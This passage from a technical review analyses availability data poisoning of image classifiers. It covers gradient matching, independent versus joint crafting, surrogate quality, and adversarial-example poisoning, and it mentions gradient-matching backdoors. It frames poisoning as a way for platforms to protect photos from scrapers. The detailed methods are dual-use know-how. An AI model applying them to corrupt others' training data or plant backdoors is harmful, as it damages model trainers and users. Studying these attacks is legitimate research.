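where φ is the angle between the directions in which the two errors point. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The last term then vanishes, and the result is the product of the two cosines. In the worst case the errors point the same way, the angles add up, and the cosine is cos(α + β).

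Suppose the poisoner matches the estimate with a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. With B = 1,000 and 5,000 pictures, the product is 0.46 and the worst case is 0.10. With 2,500 pictures, the product is 0.42 and the worst case is −0.04, in which case training on the altered pictures would slightly help the trainer. The poisoner would not notice, because the alignment loss measures agreement with the estimate and would be 0.5 in all these cases.

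Under the product rule, sampling noise can shrink a positive cosine but not make it negative, and the descent argument behind gradient matching depends on the sign. Geiping and colleagues likewise say that it is crucial for the cosines they recorded during training to be positive, and that their magnitude is less important. Their averages include many batches with one altered picture or none, so the values are small anyway. A smaller cosine allows only smaller training steps, but a modest loss of alignment should not by itself disable the attack.

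The two errors may be related. A poisoner with few pictures usually estimates the target gradient from the same pictures they then alter, so peculiarities of those pictures affect both gradients. This could help or hurt, and only a measurement on fresh pictures would show which.

### A contributor with only one class

Bias limits the cosine no matter how large the sample is. If a contributor's own pictures have the average gradient μ_c, and B_c is the noise ratio within that collection, the same derivation gives

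$$\cos(\hat\mu,\mu) \approx \frac{\cos(\mu_c,\mu)}{\sqrt{1+B_c/n}}$$

More pictures bring the denominator down to 1 but leave the numerator as it was.

The numerator can be low when a contributor has pictures of only one class. If there are ten equally common classes, every picture in a class has the same gradient, and the ten class gradients are perpendicular and equally long, that contributor gets a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, however many pictures they have. B is 9 in this example, so a random sample of 100 pictures from all ten classes gives a cosine of 0.96. Under the same assumptions, with the 8,806 people in the face-recognition training set of Fowl and colleagues, the limit for someone who has photographs of only one of them would be about 0.01. Real classes share some features, so their gradients won't be exactly perpendicular and the true limits could be higher. The limits could also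 be lower if the gradients of different classes oppose each other.

Whether this bias matters depends on what the contributor wants. A user who wants the model to fail only on their own face needs only the gradient for that face. Making the whole model useless requires the full gradient, but other contributors may supply the missing parts. If all the users in the example took part and used the same surrogate, each could match the gradient for their own class, and the sum of the ten altered gradients would point roughly in the direction of the full target. The sum would be skewed if some classes were represented much more than others. A platform with uploads from only one city or one hobby is worse off, because its whole collection is biased in the same direction and no other contributors offset that bias.

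### Taking only the target gradient from a tenth of the data

Fowl and colleagues ran two experiments with small samples, and the simpler one isolates sampling noise. They kept the surrogate trained on all of CIFAR-10 but computed the target gradient from a random 10 per cent of the pictures, or 5,000. They then altered the entire training set to match that estimate and trained the same five networks as before. Each cell in the table gives clean test accuracy in per cent, first with the full target gradient and then with the estimate.

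| Trainer's network | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 66.58 → 74.6 | 48.27 → 56.57 | 31.86 → 30.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.15 → 74.11 | 55.34 → 56.65 | 43.14 → 29.62 |
| GoogLeNet | 71.02 → 76.41 | 55.49 → 62.44 | 45.37 → 33.68 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.12 → 75.61 | 49.23 → 57.29 | 38.51 → 31.51 |
| MobileNetV2 | 66.71 → 71.54 | 51.03 → 49.14 | 39.19 → 24.45 |

The attack clearly survives. At 8/255, every network still ends up more than 30 points less accurate than it would be on clean data.

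The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Averaged over the five networks, using the estimated gradient weakens the poisoning at the two lower bounds, raising accuracy by about 6 points at 4/255 and 5 points at 8/255, but at 16/255 it lowers accuracy by about 10 points. Sampling noise doesn't explain why the attack would get stronger. The five networks agree well, but they are not independent tests because they all trained on the same pictures at each bound. If one crafting run produced an unusually strong set of perturbations, all five would show it. Unlike the results for the full gradient, those for the estimate have no error bars, and repeated baselines in the same paper differ by up to 9 points with the same training code. Random variation between crafting runs could therefore account for most of the pattern. Alternatively, a closer match to the target gradient at one set of parameters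 may be only loosely related to the harm done over a whole training run.

A random sample of 5,000 pictures is enough to estimate a useful target gradient on CIFAR-10 if the poisoner has a surrogate model trained on 50,000. A new platform would have to get that surrogate from elsewhere.

### Training the surrogate on the small sample as well

In the other experiment, the surrogate and the target gradient came from the same small subset, and Fowl and colleagues still optimised the perturbations jointly.

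| Share of CIFAR-10 used | Number of pictures | Clean test accuracy of the trainer's model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 46.66 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 44.09 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 74.64 |

Reducing the data to a tenth does not appear to weaken the attack, and the 2.6-point improvement is too small to mean anything. Halving the data again weakens the attack by over 30 points. The perturbations still do some harm, since a ResNet-18 trained on clean data reaches 93.16 per cent accuracy, but a model that is right three times out of four would satisfy many scrapers.

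Fowl and colleagues give no error bars here either, and they don't state the perturbation bound or the trainer's network. The bound was probably 8/255, which they use in every other CIFAR-10 table with a single bound. But if the network was ResNet-18, the 46.66 per cent baseline is closer to their earlier figure for 16/255 (43.14) than to the one for 8/255 (55.34). The three rows are still comparable if they all used the same settings.

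Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points, but it could explain a good part of it. If the 10 per cent result were 9 points too low and the 5 per cent result 9 points too high, the real gap would be about 13 points, and the decline would look gradual instead of sudden. The separately crafted perturbations in the table also became much weaker between 10 and 5 per cent, which makes it more likely that some of the loss there is real.

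### Could sampling noise cause the drop?

Fowl and colleagues attribute the estimated gradient's success to its direction. They argue that if it has a high cosine similarity with the full target gradient, perturbations crafted from either should perform similarly, because the poisoner never differentiates through the target gradient. This is sensible, since the target gradient enters the alignment loss as a fixed vector, so an error in it changes what the poisoner aims at but is not magnified by a further derivative. However, they do not report the cosine for any sample size, and their workshop version repeats the explanation without adding a measurement. Their results therefore don't show how high the cosine was at 10 per cent, or whether it was much lower at 5 per cent.

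The formula puts a limit on how much lower it could have been. Halving the sample multiplies the cosine by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+B/n}{1+2B/n}}$$

where n is the larger sample. This factor is never below 0.71, whatever the value of B. In absolute terms the cosine can fall by at most about 0.13, from 0.64 to 0.51, and this happens when B is about 7,100. With B = 1,000 it falls from 0.91 to 0.85.

The reduction from all the data to 10 per cent should have done at least about as much damage as the further reduction to 5 per cent. With B = 1,000, the first reduction lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0.91, a slightly larger drop than the second causes. With B = 30,000, the cosine falls from 0.79 to 0.38 and then to 0.28, so most of the drop comes from the first reduction, where the accuracy figures show no loss. For very small values of B, the two reductions lower the cosine by about the same amount. No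 value of B keeps the cosine steady down to 5,000 pictures and then makes it collapse at 2,500.

The poisoner's optimiser does not obviously cause a sudden collapse either. Signed Adam uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative, which is the inner product of the target direction with a vector that does not depend on the target. If those vectors point in random directions, the share of pixels with the wrong sign equals the angle between the estimated and true target directions divided by 180 degrees. With B = 1,000, that is about 13 per cent of pixels at n = 5,000 and 18 per cent at n = 2,500. This rough calculation suggests a gradual decline, but it covers only a single step, and errors may build up over 240 rounds.

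Sampling noise could explain the result only if the attack had a threshold in this narrow range. The worst-case rule allows such a threshold, since the cosine in the earlier example turned negative between 5,000 and 2,500 pictures. For that to happen, the matching error would have to point in almost exactly the same direction as the sampling error. Unrelated errors are very unlikely to align this closely, but reusing the same pictures for both purposes makes it harder to rule out.

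The case is weaker still because Fowl and colleagues describe the experiment as equivalent to splitting the dataset into subsets and poisoning each one separately. At 5 per cent, that would mean 20 subsets, each with its own surrogate and target gradient. If all 20 gradients came from the same surrogate, their average would be exactly the gradient of the full dataset, because together the subsets contain every picture once. The trainer combines the contributions from all the subsets, so much of the sampling noise would cancel. With 20 different surrogates, the cancellation would be less exact, but the cause would then be the differences between surrogates. The attack on ImageNet, which estimated a new target gradient for each batch of 25,000 pictures, may have benefited from the same cancellation.

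A weak surrogate is the more likely cause, because it affects both sides of the alignment loss. The poisoner uses it both to compute the target gradient and to predict how each pixel will change the crafting gradient. A better estimate of the target gradient can't correct the second calculation.

The way the surrogates were trained may have made the gradient estimates worse. Fowl and colleagues increased the number of epochs as they reduced the data, to keep the number of parameter updates about the same. That means about 400 passes through the 5,000 pictures and, by the same rule, 800 through the 2,500. A network trained on so few pictures so many times can memorise them. It then assigns nearly full probability to the correct label on every picture in the sample, but not on new ones, so a gradient computed on the sample may differ systematically from the gradient on other pictures, even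 though the sample was random. The noise formula does not cover this error because it applies only if the surrogate's parameters do not depend on which pictures the poisoner drew. The poisoner could avoid the problem by computing the target gradient on pictures kept out of the surrogate's training, but that would make the training set even smaller.

This explanation also doesn't fully account for the result with 5,000 pictures. The surrogate trained on them must have had some of the same faults, yet its perturbations worked as well as those made with all the data. Fowl and colleagues confirm that surrogates trained on subsets performed worse but do not say by how much, so readers cannot check whether quality fell sharply between 5,000 and 2,500 pictures. Joint crafting may also have contributed, since at 5 per cent the separately crafted perturbations left the trainer's model about 15 points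 less accurate.

Two further runs, which Fowl and colleagues do not report, would separate the causes. The first would use a surrogate trained on the full dataset and a target gradient estimated from 5 per cent of the data. The second would use a surrogate trained on 5 per cent and a target gradient from the full dataset. If only the second failed, the surrogate would be the cause.

### What a better surrogate is worth

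In their face-recognition experiment, Fowl and colleagues varied the surrogate directly, crafting perturbations of 8/255 for CelebA's celebrity photographs once with ResNet-18 and once with the larger ResNet-50. Besides identification, they tested verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) on four other face collections. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | No poisoning | ResNet-18 surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate |
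|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, first guess right | 91.02 | 85.54 | 79.53 |
| Identification, right person in first five | 94.65 | 91.67 | 86.88 |
| Verification, LFW | 97.93 | 95.20 | 86.75 |
| Verification, CFP | 83.84 | 76.40 | 74.64 |
| Verification, AgeDB | 85.40 | 76.88 | 63.78 |
| Verification, VGGFace2 | 84.96 | 81.88 | 70.52 |

The ResNet-50 perturbations do more harm than the ResNet-18 ones on every test, even though ResNet-18 has the same architecture as the trainer's network. On AgeDB, they lower accuracy by 21.6 points instead of 8.5. Fowl and colleagues conclude that a poisoner can make a dataset more potent simply by using a larger network. That is plausible, but the six rows all come from one set of perturbations per surrogate, each crafted with a single random start. Both surrogates also trained on the same photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how a shortage of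 data would affect either of them. A large network trained on a few thousand pictures could be a worse surrogate than a small one.

Geiping and colleagues restricted the surrogate's data in targeted attacks on ImageNet. They also had the trainer use only a random part of the altered dataset, as a scraper might. When the trainer discarded half the data, the attack succeeded in all five runs with a surrogate trained on the full dataset and in four out of five with a surrogate trained on half. When the trainer discarded 70 per cent, the attack succeeded in three out of five runs, whether the surrogate had trained on the full dataset or on 30 per cent of it. Five runs are too few to detect a moderate effect, since a single failure changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Even 30 per cent of ImageNet is nearly 400,000 pictures, far more than a new platform would have.

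A poisoner can also get a weak surrogate by training it too briefly. In CIFAR-10 tests with 1 per cent of the images altered, Geiping and colleagues found that 20 epochs of training could be enough at a bound of 16/255, but at 8/255 success kept improving with more training. A larger bound therefore seems to make up for some weakness in the surrogate. This is a problem for protectors, who need small changes and often have the least data.

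The surrogate's size and training affect the attack only through its gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) studies attacks crafted on one model and used against another, including availability poisoning of a face dataset. It identifies two of the conditions for success as agreement between the two models' gradients and the size of the attacked model's gradients with respect to its inputs. This supports the view that a surrogate fails when its gradients no longer resemble those of the trainer's network, but it does not establish how many pictures a surrogate needs for its gradients to be similar enough.

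### Alignment measured against success

A proper test of the explanation by Fowl and colleagues would require measuring the cosine with the intended target at several sample sizes and plotting it against the damage to the trained model. Related measurements exist for other kinds of poisoning. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples during training on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In one test they added 100 pictures of dresses with a coat superimposed, all labelled as dresses, to 10,800 clean pictures, and strengthened the poison by making the coat more visible. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed in different directions, and both differences grew as the poison got stronger.

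Hong and colleagues measured how far the poison departs from ordinary training, not how closely it follows a chosen target. A gradient can differ from the clean one in many directions, most of which don't help the poisoner. Their poison was also plainly visible at its strongest, and it was not subject to any limit comparable to 8/255.

Later work looks for other predictors of whether targeted poisoning will succeed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) tests gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, and finds that success varies significantly with the false class the attacker chooses, even for the same target picture. It proposes measuring the distance from the clean model's parameters to the nearest ones that would give the target the false label. The hypothesis is that a longer distance makes the attack harder, and an attacker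 can estimate the distance without poisoning anything. Another measure is a lower bound on the share of the data that the attacker must poison, but computing it requires the clean training set, which a contributor to a gradually growing collection does not have.

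## Crafting each contributor's perturbation separately

Fowl and colleagues tried a version of gradient matching that can alter one picture at a time, to avoid holding uploads back or pooling contributors' pictures. It differs from joint crafting by a single term in a derivative.

### How the cosine ties the pictures together

Joint crafting maximises the cosine between the target gradient T and the crafting gradient G, which is a sum over all the altered pictures:

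$$\cos(T,G) = \frac{\langle T, G\rangle}{\|T\|\,\|G\|}, \qquad G=\sum_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

The numerator splits into one term per picture, because ⟨T, G⟩ is the sum of the separate inner products ⟨T, gᵢ⟩. A contributor can raise their own term without knowing anything about the other pictures. The denominator does not split:

$$\|G\|^2 = \sum_i \|g_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

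The last sum runs over every pair of pictures (about 1.25 billion for CIFAR-10), so the best perturbation for one picture depends on all the others. This dependence lets joint crafting offset one picture's error with another's.

Fowl and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they differentiate. Programmers call this detaching it: the software still computes the value but ignores how it would change with the pixels. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't affect the sign of a derivative, and the optimiser, signed Adam, uses only the sign. Each contributor is then left with a separate problem:

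$$\max_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \;\langle T, g_i(\Delta_i)\rangle$$

To maximise their own inner product, a contributor needs their picture and its label, the surrogate and T. If every contributor does this, they also maximise the total, so working separately doesn't worsen the result for this objective. Any disadvantage comes from replacing the cosine with the inner product.

The inner product also has a simple interpretation. T is the gradient of the reverse loss, so moving the surrogate's parameters a small distance s against T, to θ − sT, makes the surrogate worse on clean pictures. By the chain rule,

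$$\langle T, g_i\rangle = \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\,\theta+sT),y_i\big)\Big|_{s=0}$$

A large inner product means that the loss on the altered picture falls quickly as the parameters move from θ towards θ − sT. The contributor looks for a perturbation that gives the picture a lower loss under the damaged network than under the original surrogate. Training on the altered picture moves the parameters towards those of the damaged network.

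### Where the two methods disagree

Let h be the rate at which gᵢ changes as one pixel of picture i gets brighter. It is a vector with one entry per parameter. The quotient rule gives the derivative that joint crafting uses for that pixel:

$$\frac{\partial \cos(T,G)}{\partial \Delta_i^*} = \frac{1}{\|G\|}\,\big\langle \hat T - \alpha \hat G,\; h\big\rangle$$

where T̂ and Ĝ are T and G scaled to length 1, and α is their current cosine (not an angle or a step size). Independent crafting drops the term that comes from the denominator, which leaves

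$$\frac{1}{\|G\|}\,\big\langle \hat T,\; h\big\rangle$$

The vector T̂ − αĜ is the part of T̂ perpendicular to G. Changing only the length of G does not change the cosine, so joint crafting gives such a change no weight. Independent crafting favours a longer G if G points towards T, and a shorter G if it points away. With signed steps, both methods move the pixel in the same direction unless α⟨Ĝ, h⟩ has the same sign as ⟨T̂, h⟩ and is larger in magnitude.

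For example, if a network has two parameters, with T = (3, 4) and a current sum G = (4, 0), the cosine between T and G is 0.6. Joint crafting pushes along (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), and independent crafting pushes along (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what each method does with two pixels.

| Pixel | h | Independent: ⟨T̂, h⟩ | Joint: ⟨T̂ − αĜ, h⟩ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1.6 | Both brighten it |
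| B | (3, −1) | 1.0 | −0.8 | Independent brightens it, joint darkens it |

Brightening pixel B by a tenth of a unit changes G to (4.3, −0.1). The inner product with T rises from 12 to 12.5, which is the goal of independent crafting, but the cosine falls from 0.60 to 0.58 because most of the change in G is perpendicular to T. Darkening the pixel by the same amount lowers the inner product to 11.5 and raises the cosine to 0.62.

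The cosine between the two push directions is √(1 − α²), so they coincide when G is perpendicular to T and diverge as G and T become more strongly aligned or opposed. If the vectors h point in random directions, the two methods move a fraction arcsin|α|/180° of the pixels in opposite directions, which is 3 per cent at α = 0.1, 20 per cent at 0.6 and 36 per cent at 0.9. Fowl and colleagues do not report α, so readers cannot tell from their paper how different the two sets of perturbations were.

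### A missing factor in Proposition 1

Fowl and colleagues argue that detaching the denominator makes no difference as long as the length of G stays stable when a single perturbation changes. This condition holds in a large dataset, since one picture among 50,000 contributes very little to G. But that picture contributes equally little to ⟨T, G⟩. The sign of the derivative depends on the relative size of the two effects, and the size of the dataset cancels out.

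Their Proposition 1 states the argument formally. It claims that both methods give a pixel the same perturbation if, throughout a small range around each picture,

$$\left|\frac{\partial \|G\|}{\partial \Delta_i^*}\right| < \left|\frac{\partial \langle T, g_i\rangle}{\partial \Delta_i^*}\right|$$

To check this, split the derivative of the cosine into the term that independent crafting keeps and the term that it drops:

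$$\text{kept} = \frac{1}{\|T\|\,\|G\|}\,\frac{\partial \langle T, g_i\rangle}{\partial \Delta_i^*}, \qquad \text{dropped} = \frac{\alpha}{\|G\|}\,\frac{\partial \|G\|}{\partial \Delta_i^*}$$

The signs are certain to agree if the dropped term is smaller than the kept one. Multiplying both by ‖G‖ gives the condition

$$|\alpha|\left|\frac{\partial \|G\|}{\partial \Delta_i^*}\right| < \frac{1}{\|T\|}\left|\frac{\partial \langle T, g_i\rangle}{\partial \Delta_i^*}\right|$$

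In the published proof, the dropped term has an extra ‖T‖ in its denominator, which cancels the ‖T‖ in the kept term and so removes it from the condition. The previous line also has a single picture's gradient where the sum belongs, although the next step treats it as the sum. Fowl and colleagues repeat both errors in their workshop version.

As written, the proposition is guaranteed to hold only if T has length 1 or less. Pixel B is a counterexample for a longer T. Brightening it lengthens G at a rate of 3 and raises the inner product at a rate of 5, so the stated condition holds, yet the two methods move the pixel in opposite directions. When T is scaled to length 1, the inner product rises at a rate of only 1, and the condition correctly fails. Multiplying T by 1,000 would not change any step of either method, but it would make the stated condition 1,000 times easier to meet.

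The missing factor matters because Fowl and colleagues define T as a sum over the whole dataset. If the average gradient had a length of only 0.01, the sum over 50,000 pictures would have a length of 500. Replacing T with T̂ repairs the proposition but makes the condition much more demanding. For a randomly directed h, the inner products with T̂ and Ĝ have the same typical size, so the repaired condition fails about half the time. (The methods disagree less often than that, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

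Even the repaired version guarantees identical perturbations only if it holds for every pixel, because a disagreement at one pixel sends the two runs to different points. It also assumes that signed Adam takes the sign of each derivative before averaging over past steps. Fowl and colleagues adopted the optimiser from Geiping and colleagues, and neither group specifies the order. The proposition therefore gives little reason to expect independent crafting to reproduce joint crafting, and support for that claim has to come from the experiment.

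### Results with 10 and 5 per cent of the data

Fowl and colleagues tested independent crafting in their small-sample experiment, where the surrogate and the target gradient came from the same part of CIFAR-10. The figures are the clean test accuracy of the trainer's model, in per cent.

| Share of data used | Joint | Independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46.66 | not reported | – |
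| 10% | 44.09 | 36.42 | 7.67 |
| 5% | 74.64 | 59.59 | 15.05 |

Independent crafting did more damage in both comparisons, and Fowl and colleagues conclude that it can be as effective as joint crafting and is sometimes more so. The results support equal effectiveness better than they support an advantage. The gap at 10 per cent is smaller than the spread between repeated baselines. The 15-point gap at 5 per cent is harder to dismiss, but each method had only one crafting run, which isn't enough to establish it. There is no independent result for the full dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would survive with a good surrogate, which matters to a platform that borrows a well-trained public network.

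The experiment changed a derivative but not the order in which data appear, and it did not simulate uploads over time or drift in the kind of pictures people upload. It also did not test disagreement between contributors' surrogates. Even if each subset had its own surrogate, all the surrogates would have had the same architecture and training recipe, and each would have trained on a random mix of the same ten classes.

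Some coordination may also have remained in the independent runs. Choosing the random start with the lowest alignment loss requires all the pictures, and Fowl and colleagues mention no other rule for these runs. A contributor working alone would have to compare starts by the inner product for their own picture.

Fowl and colleagues say in the abstract of their March 2021 paper that companies can use the method to protect data in real time as they release it. Fowl and colleagues left that claim out of the workshop abstract and moved the experiment to an appendix.

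### Why separate crafting might do more damage

Fowl and colleagues test no explanation for the advantage, so what follows is conjecture.

The inner product may be a better objective than the cosine because it also depends on the length of the crafting gradient, and under ordinary gradient descent a longer gradient moves the parameters further.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect evidence that the length of the gradient matters. It used gradient matching to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify any picture of a certain class once the attacker adds a small coloured patch. The attack altered 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Its success rate rose from 33.95 to 63.49 per cent when it altered the pictures with the largest training gradients instead of random ones. This changed which pictures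 were altered, but not the objective used to alter them.

When Geiping and colleagues replaced the cosine in their targeted attack with the squared distance between the two gradients, which takes length into account, success fell from 91.25 to 61.25 per cent. This drop is only weak evidence against the inner product, because the squared distance penalises a gradient for being too long as well as too short, while the inner product always favours more length in the direction of T.

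Joint crafting may also rely too much on pictures cancelling one another's sideways errors. This can produce a high cosine, but the errors cancel only at the surrogate's parameters. The trainer shuffles the 50,000 pictures into batches of 128, so two whose errors cancel will rarely share a batch, and the parameters will have moved by the time the second one appears. With independent crafting, each picture pushes towards T as strongly as its bound allows, whatever else is in the batch. A poor surrogate should make the cancellation less reliable, which would fit the larger gap at 5 per cent.

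*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) separates effective from ineffective examples among those that gradient matching produces for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. One would expect this difference if some jointly crafted images have little effect on their own, but the paper does not compare joint with independent crafting.

Independent crafting offers no way to correct sideways errors deliberately, though this may matter little in a large collection. If each altered picture's gradient has a component of length 1 along T and a sideways error of length 10 in a random direction, its cosine with T is only 0.10. In the sum over 50,000 pictures, the random errors mostly cancel and the cosine rises to 0.999 without any coordination. An error that all the pictures share does not cancel. If each gradient also had a sideways component of length 1 in the same direction, the cosine of the sum would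 stay near 0.71 however many more pictures were added. Contributors who all use the same faulty surrogate could easily share such an error, and only joint crafting would account for it.

A poisoner who can construct an example freely can also make that single example produce a chosen gradient. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* describes a method that reconstructs data points from malicious gradients, and reports reducing neural networks to random-level performance with as little as 1 per cent of the points poisoned. A photo platform has less freedom because it has to start from the user's picture and keep it recognisable.

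### What contributors would have to share

In both versions of the paper, Fowl and colleagues conclude that users could generate the perturbations themselves, without a central process. Each user's device can run the crafting, but someone still has to supply the surrogate and the target gradient, T. T has one entry for every parameter, so it is as large as the surrogate. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which take up roughly 45 megabytes at four bytes each, so each contributor would download about 90 megabytes for the surrogate and T together. A larger surrogate may give stronger perturbations, as it did in the face-recognition tests, but it would increase the download and the computation. Any files sent to thousands of users would presumably reach the trainer as well.

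For CIFAR-10, the published crafting time works out to about 0.17 seconds per picture per random start on four graphics cards, or 1.3 seconds for eight starts. Those cards processed many small pictures together, so a phone working on one large photograph would be much slower. The chain-rule formula suggests a possible shortcut, which Fowl and colleagues do not try. The coordinator could send out two networks with parameters θ + sT and θ − sT, and a contributor could estimate the derivative from the difference between the two networks' ordinary pixel gradients, without differentiating twice.

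Contributors must also know which label the trainer will give their picture, and the surrogate must have an output for that label. Both requirements are easy to meet for a label such as "cat". In face recognition, however, the labels are usually people's identities, so each new user adds a class that the surrogate was not trained on. Someone would have to extend the surrogate and recompute T before that user could alter their first photo.

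A platform that holds the clean originals can compute T and do all the crafting on its own servers. For such a platform, the benefit of independent crafting is speed, since it no longer has to wait for a batch. Contributors who won't share their originals have a harder problem. Because T is a sum, each of them could compute a part of it and send that to a coordinator to add up, but a gradient can reveal the image it was computed from. Geiping and colleagues point to earlier work that recovered training images by searching for images with a matching gradient.

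Secure aggregation, which is meant to show a coordinator only the sum of many users' updates, may not solve this. *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (Fowl, 2022) shows that in federated learning, where users send model updates instead of data, a malicious server can modify the shared model so that the updates reveal exact copies of users' data despite secure aggregation. Contributors could avoid sending gradients by computing T from public pictures, but T would be biased if their own pictures were of a different kind.

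### When the surrogate or the target gradient goes out of date

Suppose that in June, users are still crafting perturbations with files a coordinator sent out in January. People may now be uploading different kinds of pictures, which changes the best target gradient. If the cosine between the January and June targets is 0.8, and the new pictures match the January target with a cosine of 0.5, their expected cosine with the June target is about 0.4, provided the two errors are unrelated. Moderate drift therefore weakens the poisoning without reversing it. A new class is worse, because the January target was computed without any pictures from it.

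The coordinator can send out new files, but the pictures already released will keep their January perturbations. If half the collection pushes along the old target and the other half pushes equally strongly along the new one, the sum of their gradients points midway between the two targets. The cosine between that sum and the new target is 0.87 if the targets are 60 degrees apart, and 0.5 if they are 120 degrees apart. This assumes that the old perturbations still produce their intended gradients on the trainer's network.

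That assumption is doubtful even without drift. The surrogate has trained on clean pictures, while the trainer's network trains on altered ones, so its parameters take different values during training. Souri and colleagues addressed this by periodically retraining the surrogate on the partly poisoned dataset during crafting. Four such updates raised the success rate of their backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 63.49 to 85.27 per cent. On ImageNet, with 0.05 per cent of the pictures altered, two updates raised it from 22 to 44 per cent. Keeping the surrogate fixed therefore seems to weaken the attack considerably, at least for backdoors that alter very little data. However, Souri and colleagues revised the same perturbations after every update, and a platform cannot revise pictures that a scraper has already copied. It could retrain the surrogate on everything released so far, but only later uploads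 would benefit.

Contributors might also choose their own surrogates. When Souri and colleagues crafted a backdoor on ResNet-18 alone, it succeeded 85.27 per cent of the time against another ResNet-18, but only 31.96 per cent of the time against VGG11. Crafting on two copies each of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 raised success against VGG11 to 46.48 per cent, even without retraining. Using varied surrogates can therefore help, but Souri and colleagues fitted every picture to all four networks at once, whereas contributors with different surrogates would each fit their pictures to one. A mismatch between the surrogate and the victim's network may matter less for availability poisoning, since the jointly crafted perturbations of Fowl and colleagues worked against all five architectures they tried.

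## Perturbation methods that need no target gradient

Even when contributors craft their perturbations separately, gradient matching requires someone to compute a target gradient and keep it up to date. Other availability poisoning methods don't need a target gradient, and most of them also do more damage. They differ in what a contributor must have before posting a new photo, which may be the whole dataset, a surrogate, the label that the trainer will use, or a pattern that all contributors share.

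### Adversarial examples as training data

An adversarial example is a picture with a small alteration that makes an already trained network misclassify it. Attackers normally use such pictures against finished models. In their June 2021 paper, Fowl and colleagues put them in the training set instead. The poisoner trains a surrogate on clean data, freezes its parameters θ*, and looks for perturbations that raise its loss:

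$$\max_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

Each term in the objective contains only one picture, so the poisoner can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. The cosine in gradient matching can't be split up this way. For each picture, the poisoner takes 250 small steps that raise the loss, staying within the bound ε. A typical CIFAR-10 run, including training the surrogate, took about six hours on four graphics cards. Using a ready-made surrogate and a single random start would cut the time about eightfold, to roughly 0.05 seconds per picture.

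In the class-targeted variant, the poisoner also chooses which mistake the surrogate should make. A fixed permutation g assigns a different class to every class, and the poisoner lowers the loss for that false label:

$$\min_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big)$$

Fowl and colleagues number the classes and perturb each image to shift the surrogate's prediction toward the class three places later. For example, they shift every cat image toward "frog".

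On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the untargeted version reduced a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 6.25 per cent. Accuracy was 53.67 per cent with gradient matching, 31.10 per cent with DeepConfuse, which trains a separate network to produce the noise, and 19.85 per cent with Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise. The class-targeted variant was about as strong on CIFAR-10 (7.25 per cent) and far stronger on ImageNet, where it reduced accuracy to 1.45 per cent, compared with 36.63 per cent for the untargeted version. Fowl and colleagues suspect that with 1,000 classes, untargeted perturbations push most images towards the same few wrong classes, so the added features don't help a network tell the labels apart and it doesn't learn to use them.

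The class-targeted figures are the better guide for gradual release. The strength of an untargeted set depends heavily on its random start, and Fowl and colleagues say their published figures come from one of their better sets. A contributor who releases one picture at a time cannot compare finished sets, as a platform with all the clean data could. However, class targeting requires all contributors to agree on the permutation. If some of them made dogs more like cats and others made dogs more like trucks, the label "dog" would no longer be paired with one consistent false feature. Fowl and colleagues do not test how much this would weaken the poisoning.

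### Features of one class under the label of another

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so a score of 6.25 per cent means that the model has learned something false. Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features that the perturbations add. Perturbing a picture of a dog towards "cat" adds features that networks use to recognise cats, but the picture keeps the label "dog". The trainer's model learns to associate those features with "dog", so it later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. In the class-targeted experiments, the trained models confused exactly the classes that the surrogate had confused. They also classified 99.99 per cent of the altered training pictures correctly, but only 6.16 per cent of the clean originals.

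A relabelling experiment supports the explanation. Fowl and colleagues gave each altered picture the label that the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog with cat features was labelled "cat", and trained a new model on the result. Relabelling raised clean test accuracy from 6.25 to 78.98 per cent, or to 75.69 per cent when they used the surrogate's full list of probabilities instead of a single label. The surrogate's labels alone could not account for most of this recovery, because a model trained on house-number pictures from SVHN with labels from the surrogate scored only 30.19 per cent on CIFAR-10. Most of the recovery therefore came from useful features in the altered pictures.

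They also removed every original cat from a relabelled class-targeted set. The new model still recognised clean cats, although its only training examples for that class were pictures of another class altered to resemble cats. It failed on clean frogs because the removed cats had been labelled "frog".

Fowl and colleagues argue that a scraper can't defend itself by relabelling the data, because it would need the surrogate model to do so. That holds if the platform keeps its surrogate private, but probably not if it distributes the surrogate to its users. Against the class-targeted variant, the scraper might need to know only the permutation.

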